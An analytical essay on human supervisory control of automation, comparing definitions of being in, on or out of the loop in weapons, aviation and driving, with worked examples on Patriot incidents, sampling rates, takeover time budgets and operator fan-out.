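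An MIT robotic arm from the late 1970s shows what the strict sense of supervisory control requires. An operator could program it to remove a nut from a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If it met resistance, the nut was still on, so it let go, turned back and tried again. If it met none, it stopped. The arm used sensor readings to choose its next action, so the operator didn't have to command each turn.

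Many drones balance themselves in a similar way. The computer holds the aircraft's angle against gusts, and the pilot's stick only sets that angle. Such a drone has an automatic inner loop for its angle and a manual outer loop for its position. If the drone hovers in place when the pilot lets go of the stick, the computer has taken over the outer loop too. The pilot can then supervise by choosing the next place to hover. Classifying each loop therefore makes more sense than classifying the drone as a whole.

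Cummings has also used a looser definition. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), she explained supervisory control as a person trying to carry out a task with a computer mediating somewhere in the process. Taken alone, this would include the joystick drone and almost every modern aircraft. She contrasted it with manual control, in which the operator interacts directly with the task, but few vehicles now work without a computer in between. The older requirement that interaction be intermittent is a more useful way to distinguish supervisory from manual control.

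A power-station control room meets every clause of the definition. In normal running, automation adjusts the plant while operators watch it and step in to answer alarms or manage a start-up. A system can meet the definition and still leave its supervisor badly misinformed. At Three Mile Island, the operators received feedback and could send commands, so they were supervising in the full sense of the definition, but the feedback didn't show that a valve was stuck.

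### "More on-the-loop than in-the-loop"

Cummings (2006) connected supervisory control with the newer phrase "on the loop" in the abstract of *Human Supervisory Control Issues in Complex, Time-critical Systems*, a talk she gave at Cambridge on 20 July 2006. She wrote of highly automated work in which the human decision-maker is "more on-the-loop than in-the-loop", which describes a shift in degree. She didn't explain either term. This is an early use of "on the loop", but nothing in the abstract suggests that she coined it, and someone else may well have used it first.

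The arrangement is older than that abstract. *UCAVs Move Toward Feasibility* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1999) described plans for a combat drone that would probably take off, fly to its target and return by itself. The planners still spoke of keeping a "man in the loop", at least for releasing weapons. A person would thus have supervised most of the flight and authorised any use of weapons.

In a 2011 article on power stations, Cummings and a colleague gave a proper definition of "human on the loop": operators don't control the system's low-level actions, but they can intervene when needed. They contrasted this with "human in the loop" to shift attention from constant, direct control to supervision. They also wanted the operator to do more than wait for a fault, and cited an experiment in which people improved a computer's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles.

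Cummings uses "in the loop" as manual-control engineers do, to mean that a person's manual inputs are part of the control loop. Under this definition, a Patriot operator who approves every launch is on the loop, because the operator does not steer the missile. Anyone who defines the terms by approval would say the same operator is in the loop.

In her 2006 abstract, Cummings promises results from "human-in-the-loop experiments" on supervising several drones. Here she uses the phrase in a further sense, to mean only that real people took part in the simulation. By her own description, those people would have been more on the loop than in it.

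### Skill, rules and knowledge

In the same abstract, Cummings wrote that when people move from controlling to supervising, their thinking must shift from well-rehearsed skill and rule-following to judgment and reasoning. The categories come from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, who distinguished three kinds of behaviour.

Skill-based behaviour is practised until it needs little conscious thought, like the small movements that keep an aircraft at 5,000 feet. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a known procedure, such as when pilots see an engine fire warning and work through the engine fire checklist. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no procedure fits. If several instruments disagree in a way that no checklist covers, the pilots have to use what they know about the aircraft to work out what is probably wrong and what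 to do.

Cummings expects the shift because machines take over the easiest behaviour first, leaving people with whatever the designers couldn't automate. At the 2018 workshop she said that skills can be straightforward to automate if the sensors are good, but that rules are harder and knowledge harder still. She added a fourth category, expertise, which is the hardest to automate when a situation is very uncertain.

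This is a good argument about what designers can automate, but it describes a supervisor's working day less well. Much of that day is rule-based. Pilots follow procedures when they enter a new route or run a checklist, and so do operators when they answer a routine alarm. Supervisors also still need skill, because a pilot who disconnects the autopilot has to fly. The claim seems most accurate for the rare moments when the automation encounters something its designers didn't foresee. A supervisor may then need judgment to understand the problem and practised skill to deal with it, so supervision adds a demand for judgment without removing the demand for skill.

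Cummings told the workshop about a recent, limited experiment that compared supervisory and manual control of an Army drone. Supervisory control helped in normal conditions. In a simulated accident it could slow people down, though it did no worse than manual control.

The crash of American Airlines flight 965 shows all three kinds of behaviour within a few minutes. According to Cummings and colleagues, the flight from Miami was running very late on 20 December 1995 when the crew agreed to an unfamiliar route into Cali, Colombia. The captain typed the first letter of the next waypoint into the flight management system and accepted the computer's first suggestion, a waypoint 132 miles northeast of Cali. The aircraft began a wide turn to the east. The crew knew they should be flying straight in but could not tell what was wrong, so they took manual control and turned back toward Cali. By then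 they were so far off course that there were mountains in the way, and they flew into one. All but four of the people on board died.

Accepting the first suggestion was something like a rule, and probably one that usually worked. Turning the aircraft by hand was a skill the crew had. But they hadn't worked out where the wrong turn had taken them, and turning back was safe only if they knew that.

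## In, on and out of the loop: three roles and three ways to define them

When Cummings wrote in 2006 that people were moving "on the loop", she meant a control loop that a computer had taken over. The *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) used the same phrase about Boyd's loop, in a forecast of how drones would fight. Both uses are reasonable, but the same person can have a different role under each.

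### The Air Force's loop

The passage in the plan is about computing speed. According to the Air Force, technology was going from supporting people in each step of the OODA loop to taking part in every step with them. By 2047 it would be able to cut the whole loop to "micro or nano-seconds", and the loop would move toward becoming a "perceive and act" vector. The Air Force concluded that people would more and more often be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", watching while machines carried out certain decisions. Advances in AI would also let drones make combat decisions within legal and policy limits, without necessarily requiring human input.

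This seemed to follow because a person needs about a quarter of a second to respond to even a simple signal. A machine that takes a microsecond per loop completes about 250,000 loops in that time. Nobody can approve that many decisions one by one, so either the machine waits and loses its speed advantage, or the person stops approving them.

The nanosecond figure can't literally apply to a whole OODA loop, though. A radar pulse takes 100 microseconds to reach an aircraft 15 km away and return, and a drone's control surfaces take far longer than that to move. Only the computing between observation and action can shrink to nanoseconds. "Vector" is also an odd word for the result, since a vector goes one way and Boyd's diagram has several paths from action back to observation. A drone that fires without checking what it hit saves time by skipping that feedback, so it no longer completes the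 loop.

Before letting machines make lethal decisions, the U.S. Air Force wanted political and military leaders to settle whether machines should have this power, in what circumstances, with what limits, and who would be responsible for mistakes. Commanders would then set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and sometimes for each phase, much as they set rules of engagement for people. Humans watching the mission would be able to override the drone or change its level of autonomy "instantaneously".

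That promise depends on a radio link. In a later passage, the planners concede that there is "never a 100 percent guarantee" that a message will arrive. If the link fails while a drone is choosing its own targets, the person assigned to supervise it can't do so until the link comes back.

The planners also kept the older phrase "man in the loop" for the automation they wanted in the near future. This software would let one pilot and four sensor operators control up to four aircraft during the quiet parts of a mission. By Cummings's definition, that pilot is on the loop for most of the flight, because nobody can fly four aircraft by hand.

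### Boyd's loop and Cummings's compared

| | OODA, as the Air Force used it | Supervisory control, as Cummings used it |
|---|---|---|
| What the loop is | A cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting | A control loop, in which a computer measures a process and corrects it |
| Whether there is an opponent | Yes, and the opponent is making decisions too | Not necessarily; a power station has none |
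| Why the human steps back | People decide too slowly | The computer can do the routine control, which leaves people the planning and the judgment |
| What the human still does | Watches the machine carry out certain decisions, overrides it, changes its level of autonomy | Plans, instructs, monitors, intervenes and learns |

The largest practical difference is whether there is an opponent. In a fight, the other side can use each second that a person spends thinking, so human deliberation looks like a disadvantage. Power station operators have no opponent, and although some faults develop quickly, taking two more minutes to understand an odd reading is often worthwhile. Someone who applies the Air Force's reasoning to a control room will conclude that the operators should step back because they are slow, even though their slowness may be doing no harm. It would also be a mistake to apply Cummings's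 picture to air defence and assume that the supervisor will have time to think.

A person doing a single job can also be in the loop in one sense but not the other. Suppose a soldier steers a gun by hand onto targets that a computer has picked. The soldier is in the control loop, but the computer has made the main decision. A Patriot operator who approves each launch makes the decision but does not steer anything.

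The two accounts are most alike in what they leave the human to do. A commander who changes a drone's level of autonomy during a mission is doing what Sheridan called instructing, which doesn't correspond to any of Boyd's four steps. The Air Force took its reason for changing people's role from Boyd and its description of their new job from supervisory control, whether or not its planners saw it that way. This is probably why readers easily confuse the two loops.

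### Isn't the supervisor just in a slower loop?

Someone could object that nobody is ever merely "on" a loop. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, arranges Sheridan's five tasks as three nested loops. A person doing any of these tasks takes in information and acts on it, and so closes a loop. If so, "on the loop" only means "in an outer loop", and the Air Force's supervisors in 2047 will still be in the loop.

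The objection is correct about the structure. Some writers on military AI go further. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, defines meaningful human involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Under this definition, an engineer who set a weapon's limits a year before the battle could count as meaningfully involved.

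But an outer loop prevents a particular harm only if it closes in time. A supervisor can prevent the harm only when

*n* + *u* + *r* < *W*

where *n* is the time needed to notice the problem, *u* the time to understand it, *r* the time to respond (including any delay on the link), and *W* the time left before the damage is permanent.

If an autopilot lets an aircraft sink at 300 feet per minute with plenty of height to spare, a pilot who needs 40 seconds for all three steps loses 200 feet and then climbs back. The slower loop works because *W* is several minutes. An air-defence operator who has 15 seconds to stop a launch, but needs 5 seconds to notice the warning, 20 to check the target's identity by radio and 1 to press the button, is 11 seconds too late. The operator is still in a slower loop and can switch the system to another mode before the next target appears, but that doesn't protect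 the aircraft the missile was launched at.

The objection is therefore a reason to name the loop and the outcome, not to drop the distinction. If any slower loop counted, an officer who read about the launch a week later would have been in the loop for it. Annett and Giordano seem to recognise this difficulty. At the highest of their five levels of autonomy, people have strategic oversight away from the moment of execution, and the risks they list for that level include gaps in attribution and less clarity about who is in command. They call passive monitoring insufficient at the supervisory level and want fixed points at which a person must step in and review.

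Even when writers agree on what the loop is, they use different tests to decide whether a person is in, on or out of it. They may ask whether the person has authority over the machine's actions, whether the person operates the controls, or whether the person is paying attention.

### Authority: who approves and who can veto

Definitions written for weapons mostly use authority. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quotes the Air Force's sentence about moving on the loop and sorts robotic weapons into three kinds:

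- In the loop: robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command".
- On the loop: robots that can do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions".
- Out of the loop: robots "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction".

These definitions are clear. In the loop matches management by consent, on the loop matches management by exception, and out of the loop matches neither. But Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop.

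The C-RAM, a US gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, shows why a formal veto seemed too weak a test. Human Rights Watch cites the military writer Peter W. Singer, who says that the operator has half a second to override the gun and that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be its better judgment. But an Army publication describes a human operator certifying the target, which sounds like approval. The operator is therefore in the loop in the Army's account, on the loop in Singer's, and close to out of the loop if half a second is too short for the veto to count.

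Approval can be nearly as hurried. Israel's Iron Dome sends its operator a recommended response, and the operator must decide at once whether to order it to fire. That operator is fully in the loop if the role is defined by authority alone. With the German Mantis system, which protects bases from rockets and shells, the operator "only has to monitor", and Human Rights Watch found its sources unclear on whether monitoring included the power to override. Without that power, the operator would be out of the loop even while watching the whole engagement.

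US policy comes at authority from another side, by asking who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, has three definitions that matter here, and none of them mentions a loop:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
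- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The directive's categories do not correspond exactly to out of, on and in the loop. The directive treats a weapon with a supervising operator as a kind of autonomous weapon, rather than as a category between autonomous and semi-autonomous. And the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may have no control over it after launch. The Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them in ways that make it likely the missiles will find only the targets the crews selected. The operator may also select a group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, without choosing among its members.

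The definitions help determine which weapons need senior approval. Most autonomous weapons need it from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons and some operator-supervised ones don't need this approval. The exempt operator-supervised weapons include those that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise, as long as they target equipment, not people. For all these weapons, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser requirement than having a person approve every shot.

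This wording dates from January 2023, the directive's latest revision as of March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that people routinely confuse the categories.

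Some officials blur the three terms. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official states that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This is wrong by Human Rights Watch's definition, because the directive provides for weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. The official's statement can be true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

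The military's targeting doctrine gives another definition. The edition approved in April 2026 describes current "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. Management by consent is hard to place on this scale because the machine starts the process by proposing a target, but a person starts the attack by approving it.

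In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021), contractors writing for a NATO air power centre, define the roles differently again. A person in the loop has "complete control to start or stop the automation", while a person on the loop has control only over its planning. An operator who can veto a launch is on the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition but could well be in the loop by Cowen and Williams's, because a veto is a way to stop the automation.

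### Action: who operates the controls

Immanuel Barshi, a NASA scientist who studies pilots and controllers, defines the three roles by what a person is doing (*In, On, and Out of the Loop*, 2024). He writes that we are in the loop "when we have direct control of the machine". We are on the loop "when we assume a supervisory role" and only have to check that the automation works as its designers intended. We are out of the loop "when we have no control of the machine", or when we get no feedback on how the automation is managing it.

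Most of Barshi's examples are domestic. Driving a car with a manual gearbox through stop-and-go traffic keeps the driver in the loop. Someone who fills a coffee maker, sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop until the smell of coffee reaches the bedroom. To be on the loop, which Barshi calls "the tricky one", that person would have to stay up and watch the machine, know the sequence of steps it should go through, and be ready to step in if it missed one.

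This is close to the engineers' old meaning, so a Patriot operator who approves each launch is at best on the loop. Asking who operates the controls distinguishes "in" from the other two roles, but it can't distinguish "on" from "out", because the machine does the work in both. Barshi needs feedback and readiness to tell those two apart.

Barshi also puts airline dispatchers out of the loop when a neural network produces their flight plans from winds, weights, crew hours and many other inputs, through a process the dispatchers mostly can't see. A dispatcher who must accept the plan before the flight can use it would be in the loop by the authority test. But he objects that accepting a plan means little if the dispatcher can't tell how the program arrived at it.

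### Attention: who is following events

Attention matters especially in driving research because a driver can have full authority over the car without watching the road. In 2019, Natasha Merat and colleagues proposed definitions that combine attention with physical control. Drivers who control the car and monitor the driving situation are in the loop. Drivers who monitor the situation while the car drives itself are on the loop. Drivers who aren't monitoring it are out of the loop, even if they are steering.

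Barshi would count someone who steers by hand while reading a phone as in the loop, since only the driver is controlling the car. Merat and colleagues would count that driver as out of the loop. Their definition fits what most people would want to know about the driver, but it is harder to apply. An investigator can usually establish from a car's records whether the automation was on. Whether the driver was following the traffic depends on the driver's mental state, and eyes pointed at the road are only partial evidence of that.

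Attention alone can't define all three roles either. A passenger who watches the road closely follows events as well as any driver but has no control over them. Only authority gives three positions by itself (approval, veto and neither). That may be why people who write rules prefer to define the roles by authority, which is also the easiest definition to satisfy on paper.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

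The Patriot air-defence system is a good test of these definitions because its operators can switch between approving and vetoing during a battle. It entered service in the early 1980s with decision-making logic built into the weapon. Hawley and colleagues explain that this logic let operators handle more threats and engage them faster.

Semi-automatic mode is management by consent, and automatic mode is management by exception, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to veto. Hawley and colleagues write that an operator who switches to automatic mode for a ballistic missile attack trades control to the computer. The operator can take control back.

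An example with invented numbers shows how much the mode can matter. A crew faces 100 false targets and 100 real missiles, and the operator responds like this within the 15 seconds:

| Operator's response | False targets | Real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the launch | 50 | 80 |
| Rejects it | 20 | 2 |
| Hasn't decided | 30 | 18 |

Under consent, the battery fires at 50 false targets and fails to fire at 20 real missiles. Under exception, it fires at 80 false targets and fails to fire at 2 real missiles. The results differ only because of the 48 cases in which the operator hasn't decided.

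The argument for an exception is strong for ballistic missiles, because they arrive fast and one that gets through may kill many people. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriots successfully engaged such missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. The argument is weaker for aircraft, because a crew usually loses much less by waiting another 15 seconds to identify one. In that time, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers less than 4 km, while a ballistic missile coming in at 1,500 metres per second covers more than 22 km.

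A crew could therefore use automatic mode for missiles and semi-automatic mode for everything else, but crews seldom left automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues also describe a third incident, which happened between the losses of the British Tornado and the US Navy F/A-18. On 25 March 2003, the pilot of a US F-16 received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at it in self-defence, but the radar belonged to a Patriot battery.

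The two main accounts emphasise different causes of the shoot-downs. Cummings and colleagues point to automatic mode and its short veto window. Hawley and colleagues blame the system's misclassification of tracks, the moving objects it follows on radar. The two explanations are compatible, because a misclassified track produces a wrong proposal, and the mode determines what happens to that proposal if nobody acts.

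Switching to consent would probably have helped less than it seems. After the investigations, the Army admitted that operators commonly lost awareness of the air tracks and described its soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system, according to Cummings and colleagues. Such operators have little basis for questioning the computer's classification. In the invented example, consent saves the 30 false targets on which the operator was undecided, but not the 50 that the operator wrongly accepted, and greater reliance on the system would move more cases from the first group to the second. Choosing the mode by the type of threat has the same problem, because if the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the crew will switch to automatic mode for a target that needed a longer look.

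Of the three incidents, the F-16 case is the strongest evidence that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. The pilot chose to fire, so he had full authority, and he was at the controls and paying attention to the threat. He was in the loop by every definition given so far, but he fired at his own side because the warning he received was wrong.

### Some hard cases

The three tests give these answers:

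| Case | Authority | Action | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves every proposal without reading it | In | The machine acts | Out |
| An attentive person has no time to veto | On by rule, out in effect | The machine acts | On |
| A driver sleeps while the car steers and keeps its distance | On by rule, out in effect | The machine acts | Out |
| A driver steers by hand while reading a phone | In | The person acts | Out |
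| A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode | In | The machine acts | Doubtful in 2003 |
| A Patriot operator in automatic mode | On, for about 15 seconds | The machine acts | Doubtful in 2003 |

The definitions disagree most about an operator who approves every proposal without reading it. The records will list a human authorisation for every action. In the Patriot example, this operator would accept all 100 false targets, so consent and exception give identical results, and removing the approval step would change only the speed. Improving matters requires asking why the operator isn't reading the proposals. There may be too many of them, or, as with Barshi's dispatchers, they may contain little that a person could check.

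The attentive person with no time to veto has the opposite problem, and may know exactly what is about to go wrong. A longer veto window or an earlier warning would help, as would a switch to consent, so that the action does not go ahead if time runs out. More vigilance training won't help, and a better display will help only if it shortens the time needed to understand the situation. Cowen and Williams also prefer consent because having to approve actions keeps the operator engaged, but they make an exception where there is almost no time to respond.

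The sleeping driver could take over the car at any moment if awake. Barshi mentions real cases in which Tesla drivers slept while adaptive cruise control kept a set distance from the car ahead and another system followed the curves of the road. Law and design may still treat such a driver as the supervisor, but while the driver is asleep, the sum *n* + *u* + *r* includes the time it takes to wake up, and on a motorway the sum will often exceed *W*.

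A workable convention separates "in" from "on" by authority, then uses time and knowledge to decide whether a person in either role is out of the loop. By this standard, the sleeping driver and the person with no time to veto are out of the loop, and so is the operator who presses a button to approve every request without reading it.

Under this convention, a person's position depends on the moment as well as the job. The operator of a Patriot system in automatic mode may be on the loop for a slow target that appears at long range on a clear screen. Ten minutes later, with several tracks on the screen, some of them false, the same operator may be out of the loop.

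## How often a supervisor must look and how much one person can supervise

How long a supervisor can safely go between checks depends on how fast the process changes and what else the same person has to watch. Cummings's definition does not specify this interval.

### How often to look

A signal's bandwidth, *B*, is the highest frequency at which it fluctuates, in cycles per second (hertz). Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that evenly spaced samples capture the whole signal if there are at least 2*B* of them per second. If an aircraft's altitude never goes up and down faster than once every 20 seconds, its bandwidth is 0.05 hertz, so a pilot who reads the altimeter every 10 seconds has, in principle, enough information to reconstruct every rise and fall.

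Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, applied this rule to people watching instruments. They estimated from earlier studies that a look takes about 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes between dials. A person can therefore manage 2.5 looks per second, and is fully loaded when the dials' bandwidths add up to 1.25 hertz.

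With invented bandwidths, a pilot's instruments might make these demands:

| Instrument | Bandwidth | Looks needed | Share of the pilot's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.5 hertz | Every second | 40% |
| Speed | 0.1 hertz | Every 5 seconds | 8% |
| Altitude | 0.05 hertz | Every 10 seconds | 4% |

A pilot flying by hand spends about half the time looking at these three dials. If an autopilot takes over the pitch, the other two need only 12 percent of the pilot's time. Automating the inner loop removes the signal the pilot must check most often, which makes intermittent supervision possible. But if the autopilot fails, the pitch can change as fast as ever, and the pilot is no longer checking it every second.

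Senders and colleagues tested the rule by having five high-school students monitor six meters, whose bandwidths ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 hertz and together made up nearly a full load. The students pressed a switch whenever a needle moved more than 40 units from zero. After about ten hours of practice, the researchers filmed each student's eyes for about ten minutes. Equipment faults spoiled two of the five recordings.

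The other three students looked more often at the faster meters, but the differences were smaller than the rule predicts. Each extra hertz of bandwidth brought 1.34 extra looks per second instead of 2. They looked at the slowest meter about every 4.5 seconds, although every 17 seconds would have been enough, and at the fastest every 1.2 seconds, although it needed a look about every second. Senders and colleagues suggest that forgetting may be part of the reason, because a person becomes less sure of an old reading even if the needle has hardly moved.

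In one of the spoiled recordings, the fastest meter had stopped working, and nobody realised until the session was over. The student looked at the dead meter 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and not at all in the tenth. Moray (1980) warns in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* that people may come to treat very rare events as if they never happen, and stop looking at the displays that would show them. This is a particular problem with reliable automation, where the most important display may not change for months, and it can arise even before boredom sets in.

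The 2*B* rule is also stricter than most supervision requires. Supervisors rarely need to reconstruct a signal. They usually need to know only whether it is about to cross a limit, so they can wait longer when the last reading was safe. Senders and colleagues worked out how much longer. After a reading of *Y*, the next look is due when

ρ*Y* + *z*σ√(1 − ρ²) = *L*

Here *L* is the limit, σ is the signal's standard deviation and *z* sets the acceptable risk. ρ is the correlation between the last reading and the present value, and it falls from 1 toward 0 over time. The left side is a pessimistic forecast, equal to the expected value plus a margin that grows as the reading gets older.

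Suppose an aircraft's altitude has a standard deviation of 100 feet, the limit is 160 feet above the target, and the pilot accepts a risk of about 2 percent (*z* = 2). The correlation between the aircraft's current and later altitude decays exponentially with a time constant of 60 seconds. A pilot who finds the aircraft exactly on target can wait about 31 seconds before looking again. If it is 100 feet above target, the pilot should look again after about 3 seconds. A pilot who looked at fixed intervals would look too often in the first case or too late in the second.

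### What a look costs

In 1970 Sheridan proposed a rule that weighs the cost of looking against the declining value of old information. As Moray presents it, the supervisor should wait for the time *T* that makes

*V*(*T*) − *C*/*T*

as large as possible. *V*(*T*) is the value a reading still has after *T* seconds, and *C* is the cost of one look. Waiting spreads the cost over more time, but the reading goes out of date. If its value falls by *k* points per second, the best interval is √(*C*/*k*). With a cost of 50 points and a fall of 2 points per second, that is 5 seconds. If the process changes faster, so that the value falls by 8 points per second, the best interval is 2.5 seconds.

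Moray points out that even while glancing at one dial, a supervisor may miss something on another, so each glance carries more risk as the number of displays grows.

People don't follow the rule very closely. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly varying signal when each sample had a cost. Their subjects tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when those were best, much as the students looked too often at the slowest meter. This habit wastes a little effort when a supervisor has only one process to watch, but a supervisor with ten who looks too often at one has less time to look at the others.

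### The time budget for a takeover

A supervisor who looks in time still has to do something about the problem. In a takeover, the change from monitoring a system to controlling it directly, the response time *r* from the earlier inequality covers deciding what to do (*d*), acting (*a*) and waiting for the process to respond (*p*). The takeover succeeds if

*n* + *u* + *d* + *a* + *p* < *W*

where *n* and *u* are again the times needed to notice and understand the problem, and *W* is the time the hazard allows.

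How often the supervisor looks affects *n*. Someone who looks every 30 seconds may notice a problem up to 30 seconds late. The delay can be much longer if the person looks without realising that anything is wrong. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) estimates that an operator who has lost situation awareness could take anywhere from seconds to minutes to recognise that an unmanned aerial vehicle needs attention.

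Suppose a drone flying at 40 metres per second has begun to drift toward closed airspace. Its operator checks it every 30 seconds and needs 15 seconds to understand the drift, 10 to choose a new heading and 5 to enter it. The drone then takes 10 seconds to turn away.

If the boundary is 4 km away, *W* is 100 seconds. Even if the supervisor notices as late as possible, the total is 70 seconds, so the drone turns with 30 seconds to spare.

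If the boundary is only 2 km away, *W* is 50 seconds and the worst case takes 20 seconds longer than that. The steps after noticing the drift take 40 seconds, so the operator succeeds only by looking within the first 10 seconds, which happens about one time in three. After nine such incidents, an investigator might judge three of the operators good and six careless, although all nine looked at the drone on schedule.

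An alarm that sounds as soon as the drift begins would cut *n* to a second or two and make the second case workable. It would help much less where understanding the problem is the step that takes longest, as it can be in the Patriot's 15-second veto window.

### Fan-out

An operator who has to look at one drone every few seconds has little time for others. Robotics researchers express the limit as fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control effectively. It depends on two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person needs to bring it back to that level. The formula is

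*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, fan-out is 5. After spending 30 seconds on one drone, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs attention again, which is just enough to spend 30 seconds on each of four others.

This is an upper limit, because it leaves the operator no free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, four drones would keep the operator busy 80 percent of the time and three would do so 60 percent of the time, so a cautious designer would assign three.

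Cummings and Mitchell also object that the formula leaves out waiting. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator helps another, or it may wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator thinks about its problem, but they count that as part of the interaction time. Their revised formula is

*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

where *WT* is the time lost to queues and to not noticing. If it is 10 seconds, fan-out falls to 120/40 + 1 = 4.

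The formula counts each second a drone waits as time the operator spent on that drone. This is reasonable when the operator was free to help but didn't notice the problem. It is harder to justify when the drone is waiting in a queue, because the operator is then busy with another drone and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell intend the result only as a more conservative upper limit on how many vehicles one person can control, not as an exact prediction.

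In a simulation used to estimate the effect of waiting, one operator supervised four identical drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones set off with planned routes, but operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and in some cases armed and fired the weapons themselves. Including waiting times lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because of delays in noticing that a drone needed help.

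The predicted capacity fell by 36 percent even under management by exception, where the drones didn't have to wait for approval. Removing the approval step shortens the queue, but the operator still has to notice when a drone gets into trouble. A predicted maximum of ten drones would drop to about six in this mode and about three in the worst case. Every operator had four drones, so the study calculated this maximum without testing it.

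### Sixteen missiles

Cummings and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Cummings and Guerlain varied the number of vehicles each person supervised. Each participant had 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles, with 13 or 14 people assigned to each number. Participants gave the missiles high-level instructions but did not steer them. New targets arrived every four minutes at the slow tempo and every two minutes at the fast one.

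People supervising 16 missiles performed significantly worse than people supervising 8 or 12, and had poorer situation awareness. The time they spent on the task had also reached its limit. Cummings and colleagues note that studies of air traffic control have found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft, but caution that the missile results are fairly narrow.

The decline at 16 missiles appeared at both tempos, which does not quite fit the fan-out formula. If targets arrive twice as often, the missiles should need attention sooner, so neglect time falls and the operator should reach the limit with fewer missiles. Perhaps 16 separate things are hard to keep track of however slowly they change. But the experiment tested only three numbers of missiles, so a small drop in the limit, such as from 15 to 13, might not have shown up in the results.

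### Five vehicles and one plan

In the fan-out model, a vehicle's performance declines until the operator restores it, but a supervisor can also improve a plan that is already working. Cummings and other researchers tested this with five networked unmanned vehicles that searched an area and tracked targets. An algorithm divided the tasks among the vehicles, with replanning every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. In one condition, the system approved all its own plans. In the other, a person could change the vehicles' tasks or replan more often if the automation seemed to be doing badly.

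Human help raised the number of targets found by more than 20 percent, whether the interval between plans was 30, 45 or 120 seconds. It also increased the area searched at 30 and 45 seconds. At 120 seconds the automation searched about as much alone as with a person's help, so it seems to have benefited from the longer interval. The algorithm evaluated plans using values its designers had fixed in advance, but a person could recognise when those values didn't suit the situation.

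Earlier research by Cummings and two colleagues on scheduling several unmanned vehicles found that the system could perform worse if operators intervened too much. A likely reason is that a new plan can pull vehicles away from places they have nearly reached. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second covers 2.4 km in 120 seconds but only 600 metres in 30, so frequent replanning could keep it turning between distant targets without reaching any of them. The reluctance to wait that Sheridan and Rouse observed would make excessive intervention more likely.

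### When several alarms come together

Fan-out uses average times, which describe a quiet shift better than an emergency. Suppose again that each of five drones needs attention for 30 seconds out of every 150, now at random moments. An average of one drone needs attention at any moment, but two or more need it at once about 26 percent of the time.

That calculation assumes that the drones run into problems independently. A storm or a jammed radio channel can affect all of them at once, and an accident at a power station can set off many alarms together, as at Three Mile Island.

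If all five drones need help at the same moment, an operator who spends 30 seconds on each will finish with them after 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 seconds. If each drone can survive for 100 seconds without help, the operator saves three and loses two. Those 150 seconds are only about half of one percent of an eight-hour shift, so the operator's average workload would look very low.

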